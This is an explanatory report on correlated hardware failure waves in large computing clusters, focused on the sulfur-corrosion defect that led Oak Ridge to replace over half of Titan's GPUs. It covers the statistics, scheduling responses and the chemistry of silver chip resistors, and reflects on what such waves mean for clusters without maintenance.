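# Waves of correlated hardware failure in large supercomputers, and what they imply for running a cluster without maintenance

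## What does it mean for hardware failures to be correlated?

A large computing cluster consists of thousands of nearly identical computers joined by a fast network. Parts fail every day, and planners usually treat those failures as independent, meaning that once they know the failure rate, learning that one unit has failed doesn't help them predict whether another will. Failures are correlated when units fail together because of a shared cause, such as a power cut, hot or polluted air, or a defect in every part from one supplier. The best documented case is Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, where operators replaced roughly half or more of the 18,688 GPUs (processors that do many calculations in parallel) in 2016 and 2017. Correlation matters most in a cluster that nobody can repair, because failed units are never replaced.

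### How one failed part idles thousands of others

Each computer in a cluster is called a node. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) describes a 63-node cluster in which each node has eight GPUs with 192 gigabytes of memory each, about 2 terabytes of ordinary memory, and connections to separate networks for computation, storage and management. Racks hold the nodes, and many racks share the same power and cooling equipment. With 504 GPUs, this cluster is small by current standards. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2024) covers two Meta research clusters over 11 months, and one of them, RSC-1, has about 16,000 GPUs. Clusters with more than 100,000 GPUs spread over several buildings.

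Training a large AI model usually ties all of these GPUs together. At each step, every GPU calculates corrections to the model from its own share of the data, and all the GPUs must combine their corrections before any can continue. If one GPU stops working, the rest wait, and the job restarts from its last saved copy. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Hardware problems caused 78 percent of the interruptions. GPU memory caused 155 of the 678 interruptions, and cooling caused two. At 100,000 GPUs, the paper predicts a failure every 18 minutes. Since recovery takes up to 10 minutes, it predicts that the machine would do useful work only 44 percent of the time.

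Their remedy is to split the job into replicas of some thousands of GPUs each. A failure then stops only one replica, which raises the useful share to 80 percent. The total standstill therefore results largely from software design, and engineers can reduce it. But dead GPUs stay dead under either design, and their number is what matters for a cluster without maintenance.

### Transient errors and permanent failures

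A transient error leaves the hardware usable. For example, *PHOENIX* (2026) explains that cosmic rays can flip bits in memory. A restart clears this kind of fault, but a permanent failure needs a repair or a new part.

Error codes only roughly distinguish temporary faults from permanent ones. According to *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (2026), a double-bit error (a memory error that the hardware detects but cannot correct) kills the running job and calls for a GPU reset. An off-the-bus error, in which the host processor loses its connection to the GPU, calls for a reboot or a repair of the node, so the same code can mean either a minute's delay or a dead board.

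Counts of interruptions are a poor guide to permanent losses for other reasons too. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites two studies of how often restarting on the same hardware was enough. It was enough for 22.7 percent of failures across 19 large jobs at ByteDance, and for 73 percent in a study of 256 GPUs. The remaining failures can't all be counted as dead parts, because *Leto* groups hardware resets with repairs, and software can often trigger a reset remotely. A few bad machines can also cause many interruptions. Meta's engineers traced 37 interruptions from corrupted or invalid numbers to seven servers, and three of Lablup's 63 nodes accounted for more than half of the occasions on which operators kept a node out of a job.

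Failure rates from IBM's AI clusters come somewhat closer to what an unmaintained cluster would lose. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month in these clusters, and says many of the failures need repair by the vendor, but doesn't give the proportion.

### Hazard rate, annual failure rate and MTBF

The hazard rate at a given moment is the chance per unit of time that a part still working then will fail. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute, compares it to a speedometer reading, which gives the speed at one instant and may change at the next. A fleet is all the units of one kind of hardware in a machine or company. If 9,000 GPUs in a fleet are still working at the start of their 13th month and 45 fail during that month, the hazard rate is 45/9,000, or 0.5 percent a month. The calculation excludes GPUs that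 failed in their first year.

The annual failure rate is the share of units that fail in a year. Operators rarely wait a full year to estimate it. *Are Hard Drives Getting Better?*, by the cloud storage company Backblaze, divides failures by days of operation and multiplies by 365. If 1,000 GPUs run for 90 days and five fail, the rate is five failures in 90,000 GPU-days, or about 2 percent a year.

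Mean time between failures (MTBF) is total running time divided by the number of failures. If 1,000 GPUs run for a year and 20 fail, the MTBF is 50 years. This is another way of stating that 2 percent of the GPUs failed in a year, and it doesn't predict that any GPU will run for 50 years. Many papers call the same quantity "mean time to failure".

Datasheet failure figures are easy to misread. *Disk failures in the real world* (Schroeder and Gibson, 2007) compared manufacturers' figures with replacement records for about 100,000 hard drives. A datasheet mean time to failure of 1,000,000 hours, or 114 years, implies that 0.88 percent of drives fail each year. Customers commonly replaced 2 to 4 percent a year, and up to 13 percent on some systems. Part of the gap exists because customers and vendors define failure differently. For example, one vendor found nothing wrong with 43 percent of the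 drives that customers sent back.

A machine's MTBF is the MTBF of one part divided by the number of parts. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that a 100,000-GPU cluster would see its first job failure in under half an hour even if each network link had an MTBF of five years. Five years is about 43,800 hours, which across 100,000 links gives one failure every 26 minutes. Kokolis and colleagues measured 6.50 failures per 1,000 node-days on RSC-1. A job on 16,384 GPUs occupies 2,048 nodes, so it would fail about 13 times a day, or once every 1.8 hours, as they project. But the 7.9 hours they report for jobs on 1,024 GPUs is well below the roughly 29 hours that the same rate implies.

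### The bathtub curve

All of these measures can change as a fleet ages. A plot of hazard rate against age is often shaped like a bathtub, and NIST divides this curve into three phases. In the early failure phase, the rate starts high and falls over several weeks to a few months. It then stays roughly level for a long period, in which most systems spend most of their lives. Finally, the rate climbs as materials degrade. This last phase is called wear-out, which means failure that becomes more likely with age or accumulated stress.

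*LLM-PRISM* (2026) describes physical causes of permanent GPU faults that fit the early and late ends of the bathtub curve. Early faults occur when factory testing misses defective chips and when marginal structures fail in the first period of use. Much later, slow damage to transistors and wiring becomes the main cause. A new product line can have additional problems because its design is new as well as its individual units, and *SIGMA* (2025) describes frequent disruptions on newly introduced AI accelerators.

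Real fleets follow the curve loosely. Backblaze has drawn it for its own hard drives at three dates:

| Data up to | Peak annual failure rate | Age at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 13.73% | 3 years 3 months |
| 2021 | 14.24% | 7 years 9 months |
| 2025 | 4.25% | 10 years 3 months |

At Backblaze, the age at which drives failed most often rose from about three years to about ten. Some of that change may come from the company now retiring working drives before they can fail. In Schroeder and Gibson's data, replacement rates for drives with a nominal life of five years rose steadily with age, with hardly any level stretch. Texas Instruments' *Reliability terminology* says that manufacturers rarely have enough data on early and late failures to calibrate the failure-rate curve for a product, so they estimate its shape from models.

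### The constant-hazard formula

On the level floor of the bathtub the hazard rate is a constant, written λ (lambda). In every short interval the same fraction of the surviving units fails, so the survivors dwindle the way a radioactive sample does:

S(t) = exp(−λt)

Here S(t) is the share of units still working at age t, and the MTBF is 1/λ. With λ at 0.02 a year, 90 percent of a fleet still works after five years, 82 percent after ten, and half after about 35. A whole machine can have a short MTBF even when most of its units last for years. If each link had an MTBF of five years, link failures would interrupt the 100,000-GPU cluster every 26 minutes at first, yet 82 percent of the links would still work after a year without repairs.

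The formula is simple because it assumes a constant hazard, under which a nine-year-old GPU is as likely to survive the next year as a new one. NIST recommends it for the level period, provided that early failures and wear-out are not a concern. When the hazard changes over time, the more general formula is S(t) = exp(−H(t)), where H(t) is the hazard added up over the unit's life so far.

### Independence, with coins

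Suppose each of 10,000 GPUs has a 2 percent chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others. About 200 will fail that year, and the total will almost always be between 160 and 240.

If a single coin toss decides for the whole fleet, each GPU still has a 2 percent chance of failing, and the average over many such fleets is still 200 failures a year. But one fleet in 50 loses every GPU, and the rest lose none. The chance that any two GPUs both fail is now 2 percent, fifty times the 0.04 percent (0.02 × 0.02) for separate coins. The annual failure rate is the same in both cases, so an operator cannot tell from it which kind of fleet they have.

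The definition needs the condition "once the failure rate is known" because an owner who does not know how the coins are weighted learns something about all of them from the first few tosses, even if each GPU has its own coin. Those tosses change the owner's estimate of the weighting, but they are still independent.

### Shared events, shared environments and shared defects

Nuclear engineers have long had to look for shared causes of failure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) groups components that are alike in manufacturer, maintenance or environment, because a single cause could disable all of them. A computing cluster is close to an extreme case of such a group, since it contains thousands of copies of one node. Its failures can become correlated in three ways.

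One cause of correlated failures is a shared event, such as a power cut that takes down every node on a circuit at once. This kind of correlation is the easiest to notice and often the easiest to undo. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) attributes most of the node failures it describes to power faults, which the provider promptly fixed.

A shared environment causes correlated failures more slowly. Heat and humidity speed up the chemistry in every unit they reach. For temperature, NIST gives the Arrhenius equation, in which the acceleration depends on the activation energy, a property of the material and the process. At activation energies of 0.5 and 1.0 electronvolts, both within NIST's typical range, warming a part from 30 to 40 °C shortens its life by factors of 1.8 and 3.4. Polluted air can also shorten the life of parts by corroding metal. Units still fail on different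 days, so the failures in a log may look random while the hazard rate of the whole room is climbing.

The last way failures can be correlated is through a shared defect that develops with age. Units from one batch (those with a common design, supplier or production period) may all contain the same flawed material and work normally for months or years until it fails. Schroeder and Gibson mention a customer who had 11,000 drives replaced in October 2006, after a lubricant broke down and the drives began to make errors when writing data. Backblaze, which buys in bulk, warns that a bad model can mean a large group of drives "failing all at once". Spares offer little protection if they come from the same batch and the defect develops in storage as well as in use.

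Defects and the environment often combine to cause failures. A weak part may last indefinitely in clean, cool air but fail within a few years in worse conditions. This makes it hard to tell afterwards whether the defect or the environment caused the failure.

### What counts as a failure wave

A failure wave is a rise in permanent failures across a fleet, over weeks to years, from one shared cause. This definition excludes serious problems that are temporary or confined to a few nodes. On RSC-1, the failure rate varied between about 2.5 and 17.5 per 1,000 node-days within a year. A driver bug was the main source of job failures in late 2023, and a handful of nodes produced a burst of network-link failures in the summer of 2024. Both episodes were correlated, but neither was a failure wave, because engineers fixed the driver bug in software and the link failures affected too few nodes to threaten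 the fleet. An unmaintained cluster could in principle survive either one, by installing a patch remotely or routing work around the bad nodes. It could also survive a power cut if the power came back, but it could not recover from the permanent failure of thousands of boards.

During Meta's 32,000-GPU job, a firmware bug switched storage drives into read-only mode. This failure is harder to classify because the drives are permanently lost only if nobody can reverse the change remotely.

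Failure waves matter for forecasting because a fleet's early record may show no sign of them. Suppose an owner measures a hazard of 0.02 a year over a fleet's first four years. If the hazard stays constant, 89 percent of the units will still be working after six years. But if a defect matures at the end of year four and raises the hazard to 0.5 a year, the accumulated hazard after six years is 4 × 0.02 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.08, and only exp(−1.08), or 34 percent, will still be working. The first four years of data are the same in both cases. A larger fleet would not have revealed the defect, because the precision of an estimate depends on the number of failures, and a defect that has yet to mature has produced none. NIST points out that a test in which 5 of 10 units fail is more informative than one in which 2 of 1,000 do.

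## What happened to Titan's GPUs?

Titan ran at Oak Ridge from late 2012 until August 2, 2019, and began as the fastest supercomputer in the world. Cray built it with NVIDIA Tesla K20X GPUs. Each of its 18,688 nodes had a 16-core main processor and one GPU on a removable module. Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues (2020), in *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, report that Titan needed three rounds of rework because of its GPUs. The first two addressed the GPUs' mechanical assembly, and the last addressed their circuit boards in response to the failure wave of 2015 to 2017.

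### Cracking solder in 2013

Titan had a widespread defect before it entered full service. To pass its final tests, the machine had to complete 95 percent of its runs over 14 days of stress testing. It completed only 92 to 93 percent, according to HotHardware's *Solder Problems Trip Up Titan Supercomputer, Delay Final Certification*. Engineers took several months to trace the problem to too much gold in connectors on Cray's motherboards. Gold makes tin-based solder brittle, so joints cracked and interfered with communication between the GPUs and the main processors. The laboratory released the full machine to its users on May 31, 2013.

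The stress tests caught this defect because it caused trouble within days. The later defect took over two years to show, so the tests could not have caught it. They added up to more than 700 years of running time across 18,688 GPUs, but each GPU ran for only 14 days.

### Two quiet years

Titan then had about one failure a week, where its planners had projected one a day. *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* (Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues, 2018), the fullest account of the episode by the people who ran the machine, gives both figures. It takes the weekly figure from two years of GPU data in *Reliability Lessons Learned From GPU Experience With The Titan Supercomputer* (Tiwari, Gupta and colleagues, 2015). Arthur Bland, one of the facility's managers, said that Titan was more stable than Jaguar, its predecessor without GPUs. In The Next Platform's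 *Lessons Learned on the World’s Largest GPU Supercomputer*, he gave some of the credit to hardware changes that Cray and NVIDIA had made, a few of them at the last minute.

One failure a week among 18,688 GPUs is an annual failure rate of 0.28 percent. Permanent losses were probably rarer, because the weekly figure counts failed jobs, including those stopped by transient errors. An owner who extrapolated from these two years would have expected to lose at most 1.4 percent of the GPUs in five years.

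### The rise from July 2015

GPU failures began to increase in July 2015, about two years after Titan entered production, but the increase was easy to miss at first. Double-bit errors stopped 58 jobs in 2015 and 47 in just the first two months of 2016, about five times as many per day.

Titan's operators worried about spare parts before they knew how many they would need. On January 8, 2016, the facility added "decreasing availability of spare parts as Titan ages" to its risk register, according to *High Performance Computing Facility Operational Assessment 2016* (Adamson, Barker and colleagues, 2017), the facility's yearly report to the US Department of Energy. The scale of the problem became clear only with a large group of losses in April 2016, nine months after the rise had begun.

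At the peak, Titan lost an average of 12 nodes a day. At that rate, it would have lost 23 percent of its GPUs in a year, 84 times the rate in the quiet years.

Accounts differ slightly on when failures peaked. In *Learning from Five-year Resource-Utilization Data of Titan System*, Wang, Oral and colleagues put the peak in 2016 and the end of the episode in early 2017. Zimmer and colleagues write that failures accelerated into early 2017 and that Titan had been in service for three and a half years at the peak. Counting from May 2013 puts the peak in late 2016, which more or less fits both accounts.

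The wave hardly shows in the facility's headline statistics. Titan was available to users 97.0 percent of the time in both 2015 and 2016, and its mean time to failure rose from 1,089 hours to 1,751 hours. *High Performance Computing Facility Operational Assessment 2017* (Abston, Adamson and colleagues, 2018) reports 98.1 percent availability and a mean time to failure of 1,741 hours for 2017. These statistics count only outages of the entire machine, and Titan had four unscheduled ones in each of 2016 and 2017. Twelve dead nodes are 0.06 percent of Titan, so the machine still counted as available while node failures killed jobs and technicians replaced GPUs.

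The overall share of failed jobs was also a poor warning. Wang and colleagues found that it fell from 19 percent in 2015 to 14 percent in 2016 and 11 percent in 2017. They counted any job that ended with an error code as failed, whatever the reason, and about 60 percent of the jobs used a single node. This gave 691,094 failed jobs in 2016, far too many for a few thousand failing GPUs to noticeably change the total. Only a count of failed GPUs, or of failures in the largest jobs, would have revealed the wave.

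### Why failing GPUs stayed in service

The operators later learned that a sharp increase in double-bit errors on one node meant its GPU was dying, but early in the wave they had no reason to think so. A double-bit error can also happen in healthy memory, and a GPU may run for years after one, so their rule was to remove a GPU only after it had produced several.

This rule made sense when few GPUs were failing, because removing every GPU at its first error would have wasted good parts. During the wave, it meant that a failing GPU would stop one job, return to service, and stop another. Zimmer and colleagues write that a single GPU could cause the loss of several jobs and their data before technicians removed it.

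GPU failures disrupted the largest jobs most, because the failure of any one of a job's thousands of GPUs could end it. The facility's main purpose was to run these "leadership jobs", which use at least 20 percent of the machine, or about 3,750 nodes. A leadership job could run for up to 24 hours, often after waiting in the queue for days or weeks.

### The cause, and a part that NVIDIA had stopped making

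The laboratory, Cray and NVIDIA investigated the failures together. They found that GPUs were more likely to fail if they ran hotter or had been in service longer. By late 2016 they had traced the cause to a manufacturing problem on the card rather than in the GPU chip. The cards carried resistors without protection against sulfur, and these corroded until the circuit broke. Leaving a GPU idle did not protect it because, as Wang and colleagues explain, the resistor only had to be carrying current for this to happen.

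The facility's description of the problem changed. In their summary for 2016, Adamson and colleagues called the higher failure rate "expected in a large heterogeneous system that is aging", although they also reported a failed component on the GPU module. A year later, Abston and colleagues called it a manufacturing defect. Age played a part, since the defect took years to develop. But new modules of the original design would eventually have developed it too, so anyone who blamed age alone would have been wrong to expect them to solve the problem.

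Technicians could not easily repair the resistors, so each failure made a whole module unusable. By then NVIDIA no longer made the K20X, and it had not expected so many failures when it forecast how many spares customers would need. The partners eventually found some replacement GPUs and had others manufactured without the defect, but they never had enough for all 18,688 nodes.

The assessments for 2016 and 2017 both state, based on a forecast by Cray and NVIDIA, that the stock of spares would last for the rest of Titan's life. Part of that stock was of doubtful quality. Abston and colleagues mention that the facility supplemented its limited supply with old GPUs that technicians had removed because NVIDIA's model predicted they would fail. Those GPUs still worked, but they had the same defect and several years of wear.

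### Choosing which GPUs to replace

Until December 2016, Cray replaced GPUs after they failed. That month the laboratory changed its service agreement so that technicians would replace the GPUs most likely to fail next. Adamson and colleagues report that failures declined within a month. That is quick, but plausible if technicians first replaced the GPUs closest to failure.

NVIDIA chose the GPUs with a predictive model based on each GPU's age, past failures, position in the room and in its cabinet, and exposure to heat over time. Heat was the main contributor. GPUs at the top of a cabinet failed sooner and more often than those lower down.

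When failures were at their peak, the model was more than 90 percent accurate, which Zimmer and colleagues measured as the share of actual failures it had predicted. This measure doesn't count the flagged GPUs that would have kept working, so a model that flagged the entire fleet would score 100 percent. Suppose NVIDIA had flagged 9,500 GPUs, about half of the fleet. A random list of that size would have included about half of the failures. If NVIDIA's list had included 90 percent of them, a flagged GPU would have been almost nine times as likely to fail as an unflagged one. That would be a very good basis for deciding where to send scarce parts, even if many of the flagged GPUs had years left.

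The model's accuracy fell as technicians replaced GPUs, because they removed the ones whose failure was easiest to predict. The failures that remained were fewer and more scattered.

### How many GPUs the laboratory replaced

Published counts range from 8,500 to 11,000. They differ mainly because they refer to different dates:

| Date | GPUs replaced | Share of 18,688 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
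| Early 2017 | About 8,500 | 45% | Zimmer and colleagues |
| July 2017 | 9,500 | 51% | Zimmer and colleagues |
| March 2018 | 11,000 | 59% | Abston and colleagues |

The statement that Titan lost "about half" of its GPUs comes from the July 2017 count. The figure of 11,000 comes from the facility's own assessment, according to which the operators kept another 500 new modules as spares. The 11,000 figure is a count of modules rather than nodes, so if any node received two new modules, slightly less than 59 percent of nodes had a replacement.

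None of these figures is a count of failures. If Titan had lost 12 GPUs a day from the start of July 2015 to the end of March 2017, about 640 days, the total would have been about 7,700, still fewer than the 8,500 that technicians had replaced by early 2017. Losses were far below 12 a day for much of that time. If they had risen steadily from almost zero to 12 a day, the total would have been about 3,800. So a large share of the replaced GPUs, quite possibly more than half, were still working when technicians removed them. Many of these would have failed later, but the replacement counts alone don't show how many.

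### Moving the large jobs onto new GPUs

Even after the replacements brought the failure rate down, large jobs failed more often than they had in the quiet years. Technicians had installed new modules wherever the model predicted failures, so the new modules were scattered throughout the machine. Almost every large job therefore ran on a random mixture of new and old GPUs, and the failure of a single old one could stop it.

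Zimmer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a job that uses 4,000 nodes for 24 hours. They assume that the 9,500 new GPUs have one failure a day between them, and that the 9,188 old ones have five. The job's failure rate is the sum of the contributions from its two groups:

failures per day = (new GPUs × 1/9,500) + (old GPUs × 5/9,188)

This gives 2.18 failures a day (an MTBF of 11 hours) with 4,000 old GPUs and 0.42 a day (57 hours) with 4,000 new ones. The last column below shows the chance that the job runs for its full 24 hours without a GPU failure, calculated as exp(−24/MTBF), which assumes a constant hazard.

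| New GPUs | Old GPUs | MTBF | Chance of 24 hours without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 11.0 hours | 11% |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 13.8 hours | 18% |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 18.5 hours | 27% |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 27.9 hours | 42% |
| 4,000 | 0 | 57.0 hours | 66% |

Most of the increase in MTBF comes from replacing the last of the old GPUs. Replacing the first 1,000 adds less than 3 hours, while replacing the last 1,000 adds 29 hours. A job running on an equal mix of old and new GPUs fails about three times as often as one running only on new GPUs, so scattering the new modules among old ones wasted much of their benefit to large jobs.

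The assumed rates are round numbers for what the paper calls a simplistic picture of the machine. At five failures a day among 9,188 old GPUs, a full fleet of old GPUs would have about ten a day, which is close to the peak of 12. If the assumption is roughly right, the wave had not subsided on its own by 2017, and the failure rate fell mainly because so many new modules had been installed. Even the rate assumed for the new GPUs, one failure a day among 9,500, is about 14 times the rate per GPU that the whole fleet had in its first two years.

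The laboratory considered several ways of giving large jobs better GPUs. A separate queue for the new GPUs might have left some nodes idle or made users wait longer. Asking users whether they needed a GPU would have required incentives, which people might have abused. Physically moving the GPUs into one block was impractical, and old GPUs that moved to hotter positions would have failed sooner.

The solution was to reorder the list from which Titan's scheduler assigned nodes. The scheduler started at the top of the list, which followed the layout of the network so that neighboring nodes could communicate quickly. Since 2015 it had also assigned jobs of up to 16 nodes from the bottom, to keep them out of the way of larger jobs. The new method, called age-aware scheduling, moved all the nodes with new GPUs to the top and otherwise kept the order within the new and old groups. Large jobs then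 tended to receive new GPUs, and the smallest jobs received old ones.

This doesn't prevent any failures, but it reduces how much computing time they waste. A 4,000-node job that fails after 20 hours without saving its progress loses 80,000 node-hours. A 100-node job on Titan could run for at most two hours, so it could lose no more than 200 node-hours.

Before changing the real machine, the researchers replayed a month of about 4,000 past jobs in a simulator. Reordering the list gave large jobs about 200,000 more hours a week on new GPUs. A second change, which sent jobs that didn't use GPUs to the bottom of the list, added another 100,000. Together the two changes gave large jobs 33 percent more time on low-failure GPUs. That combined gain was only simulated, because Titan adopted the reordering in July 2017 but the second change was still in development in 2018. Some large jobs in the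 simulation received no new GPUs because another large job had already taken them, and the order of the list makes no difference to a job that fills the whole machine.

The new order also placed some cooperating nodes further apart on the network. The researchers ran seven scientific programs and benchmarks on 4,096 and 8,192 nodes, first in an eight-hour test on an otherwise empty Titan and then alongside normal work. Only one benchmark, which models part of a supernova, seemed to run slower.

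The results in production were good, though hard to separate from other changes. Large jobs had historically suffered about 55 percent of the failures from double-bit errors, but their share fell to about 45 percent between August and November 2017 and to 32 percent between January and March 2018. It jumped in three other months, when users ran more jobs on over 10,000 nodes. To check whether the reordering was responsible, Zimmer and colleagues worked out which jobs the failures of autumn 2017 would have hit under the old list. For October, large jobs would have suffered 69 percent of the failures instead of 43 percent. Zimmer and colleagues point out that GPUs might have failed at other times under a different workload. The comparison is still better evidence than the before-and-after figures because it uses the same failures under both lists.

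### How users adapted

Titan's users began protecting their jobs from failures long before the scheduler changed. Some ran smaller jobs, hoping to avoid bad GPUs. Others requested one or two more nodes than they needed and set their jobs to restart automatically on a spare if a node failed. Wang and colleagues learned of these habits from conversations and help requests, so there is good evidence that they existed, but nobody counted how many people adopted them.

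The job records fit this account. Users submitted 4.7 million jobs in 2016 and 2.8 million in 2017. Among jobs on 10,000 nodes or more, the share that used GPUs fell from 58.5 percent in 2015 to 41.6 percent in 2016, then rose to 77.9 percent in 2017. Among jobs on roughly 2,000 to 4,000 nodes, the share rose from 39.4 percent to 53.2 percent, then fell to 44.1 percent. This pattern is consistent with users splitting their GPU work into smaller jobs while the wave lasted. The number of jobs alone is weaker evidence, because a few projects with many single-node runs could have raised it for unrelated reasons.

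Programs also read and wrote far more data in 2016 than in any other year from 2015 to 2019. Wang and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that users may have saved their progress more often and restarted more often from the saved copies.

Avoiding the largest jobs harmed science, since Titan existed to run calculations that would not fit anywhere else, but the harm seems to have been moderate. Leadership jobs used 64 percent of the computing time in 2015 and 59 percent in 2016, well above the facility's target of 35 percent. In the program that received the most time on Titan, their share fell from 71 to 62 percent. The facility delivered slightly more computing time in 2016 than in 2015, and more again in 2017.

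### What software did and what needed hands

Much of the response needed no physical access to the machine, so a cluster without maintenance could do the same. Operators could remove a failing node from service with a command. NVIDIA's model used records of age, position and temperature, the reordered list was a software change, and users could arrange spare nodes and restarts themselves. A cluster without maintenance could also adopt a stricter rule for double-bit errors, but it would permanently lose some healthy GPUs because nobody could test them and put them back.

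The steps that restored capacity, however, depended on factories and people. Someone had to rework the connectors in 2013. Investigators had to trace the failures to one small component on the card, which would be difficult without failed cards to examine. Manufacturers had to produce new modules of a discontinued model, and technicians had to install about 11,000 of them.

Some of the software also depended on the new hardware. Age-aware scheduling worked because Titan had thousands of new GPUs to put at the top of the list. In a cluster with only old GPUs, the scheduler could still favor those in cooler positions, but the best and worst GPUs would probably differ less, and the best would be aging too. Without replacements, losing 12 nodes a day would have shrunk Titan by about 2 percent of its original size every month while that rate lasted.

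## How does polluted air disable a resistor?

Titan's GPU modules failed because sulfur from the air turned silver inside a few of their resistors into a compound that barely conducts. A resistor limits the current in a circuit. The ones that failed were chip resistors, tiny blocks soldered flat onto the board.

### The silver inside a chip resistor

KOA's *Sulfuration of Resistors*, a technical note from a resistor manufacturer, describes the usual thick-film design. A strip of resistive material lies on a base. An internal electrode at each end of the strip, a thin layer containing silver, carries current in and out. A protective coating covers the strip, and an external electrode at each end connects the resistor to the board.

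The weak point is the line where the coating meets the external electrode. The seal is imperfect, and the silver lies just beneath it. Sulfur enters along this line and reacts with the silver in three steps:

Ag → Ag⁺ + e⁻

S + 2e⁻ → S²⁻

2Ag⁺ + S²⁻ → Ag₂S

Silver atoms lose electrons to sulfur atoms, and the two combine into silver sulfide, the black tarnish on old jewelry. Silver sulfide takes up more room than the silver it replaces. According to ASHRAE's *Gaseous and Particulate Contamination Guidelines for Data Centers* (2009), a white paper from an American society of heating and cooling engineers, the swelling breaks the resistor's seal and exposes more silver. The reaction continues until no silver is left in that section of the electrode, and the circuit opens, so current can no longer flow.

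The quality of the seal varies. *The corrosion of electronic resistors* (2007) attributes the corrosion to poor overlap between the layers, which let silver and sulfur move along the boundary. It also let the nickel layer touch the silver, forming an electrochemical cell, a kind of battery that drives corrosion.

A resistor can lose most of this silver with almost no effect on the circuit. If the silver contributes 0.01 ohms to a 100-ohm resistor, losing 90 percent of its cross-section raises its resistance to 0.1 ohms, which changes the total by less than 0.1 percent. Losing 99.9 percent adds about 10 ohms, and the circuit opens soon afterwards. Electrical tests would therefore miss most of the damage until shortly before the resistor fails.

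### Two ways to keep sulfur from the silver

Anti-sulfur resistors use one of two designs. The first adds a layer between the protective coating and the external electrode, which lengthens the path that gas must take. KOA warns that this only delays corrosion, because some gas still gets through. The second replaces the silver with a material that reacts with sulfur slowly or not at all. KOA, which sells the second kind, reports that its resistance changed by less than 0.3 percent after 500 hours in oil containing 3.5 percent sulfur at 105 °C.

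Coating the finished circuit board is a less dependable alternative. In *Conformal Coating Prevention and Analysis of Resistor Silver Sulfide Corrosion*, Campbell, Cole and colleagues tested seven coatings on ordinary resistors in sulfur vapor. Two epoxies worked well, with one failure between them after 140 days at 105 °C. Four coatings, including an acrylic, were no better than a bare board, and one made the resistors fail sooner. KOA nevertheless recommends acrylic rather than silicone, which absorbs sulfur and moisture.

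### The diagnosis at Titan

*Cray System Monitoring* (Ahlgren, Andersson and colleagues) describes how investigators traced the failures to resistors. NVIDIA found a few resistors in a failed module whose resistance was far above specification. More failed modules had the same fault. The investigators then cut resistors open and saw silver sulfide where there should have been conducting material. X-ray measurements confirmed that sulfur was present, and it was still there after they etched away the surface, which ruled out surface dirt.

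The high readings suggest that at least some resistors drifted before their circuits opened. This drift might explain why failing GPUs often produced a burst of double-bit errors, although neither Ahlgren and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues attribute the errors to it.

The evidence about the parts is much stronger than the evidence about the air. The investigators also checked the air's quality, temperature, humidity and flow, but these assessments were "time-consuming and inconclusive", according to the slides for *Cray System Monitoring*. Ahlgren and colleagues give no sulfur level for Titan's room, so it is unclear whether the air was unusually polluted or the resistors were unusually sensitive.

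Blue Waters, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, had 4,228 K20X GPUs, the same model as Titan's. *Blue Waters System and Component Reliability*, by Bode, King and colleagues, reports that most came from the same manufacturing batch as Titan's. Operators replaced only 123 of the 4,228, or 2.9 percent, in about eight years, whereas Oak Ridge replaced about 59 percent of Titan's. The paper doesn't explain the difference or say which resistors the Blue Waters GPUs had. If the resistors were the same, some difference between the sites must have mattered a great deal, and the obvious candidates are cleaner air or cooler boards at Blue Waters. A forecast based on the batch alone would have been badly wrong for at least one machine.

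### Gas, humidity, heat and current

The mixture of gases matters most, so the concentration of one gas is a poor guide to the risk. A laboratory study in ASHRAE's *Controlling Data Centers' Air Pollution, Environmental Control to Ensure Equipment, Systems Reliability* (2020) exposed strips of silver and copper to mixtures of five pollutants. Silver corroded significantly only when the mixture included hydrogen sulfide, at 10 parts per billion. ASHRAE describes this gas as a local problem that depends on activities in and around a data center. The 2009 white paper adds that hydrogen sulfide does little damage alone but becomes very corrosive when combined with nitrogen dioxide or ozone.

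In the ASHRAE study, raising humidity from 50 to 80 percent made copper corrode much faster but did not significantly increase the corrosion of silver. Dry air therefore does not protect a resistor, even though it protects other parts of the board.

The effect of heat is harder to determine. Campbell and colleagues kept resistors in a chamber with solid sulfur, which gives off vapor, at 60, 80 and 105 °C. The hotter resistors failed sooner, and the median lifetimes gave an activation energy of 0.60 electronvolts. At that value, a resistor lasts about 12 times as long at 60 °C as at 105 °C.

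However, warming the chamber also puts more sulfur into its air. In a similar chamber, SMT007 Magazine reports 0.15 parts per million of sulfur at 40 °C and 0.3 at 50 °C. If corrosion is proportional to the amount of sulfur, the doubling alone would produce an apparent activation energy of about 0.60 electronvolts. The close match to the measured value may be a coincidence, since the chambers and temperatures differed. But the extra sulfur vapor could explain much of the measured effect, and a hot GPU does not add sulfur to the air around it.

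The ASHRAE study avoided this problem by fixing the gas concentrations. Silver still corroded significantly at 28 °C, but ASHRAE doesn't report that it corroded faster than at 21 °C, and copper corroded more slowly. The best evidence that heat matters comes from Titan, where Zimmer and colleagues name it as the main contributor to failure. Heat might do damage indirectly, for instance if repeated warming and cooling widened the gap at the edge of the coating, but none of these studies tested that.

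Electrical current appears to matter little. GPUs on Titan failed even when idle, and although idle GPUs still carry some current, the reaction needs only silver and sulfur. In the ASHRAE study, applying a voltage to test boards slightly reduced corrosion, probably because it warmed the copper.

### Would unpowered spares be safe?

Switching a spare off would not protect it from sulfur in the air. ASHRAE concludes that wherever hydrogen sulfide is present, any component that uses silver can corrode, whatever the temperature and humidity. An unpowered board may corrode more slowly because it is cooler and no fan blows air across it, but none of these sources includes a measurement of how much longer it would last.

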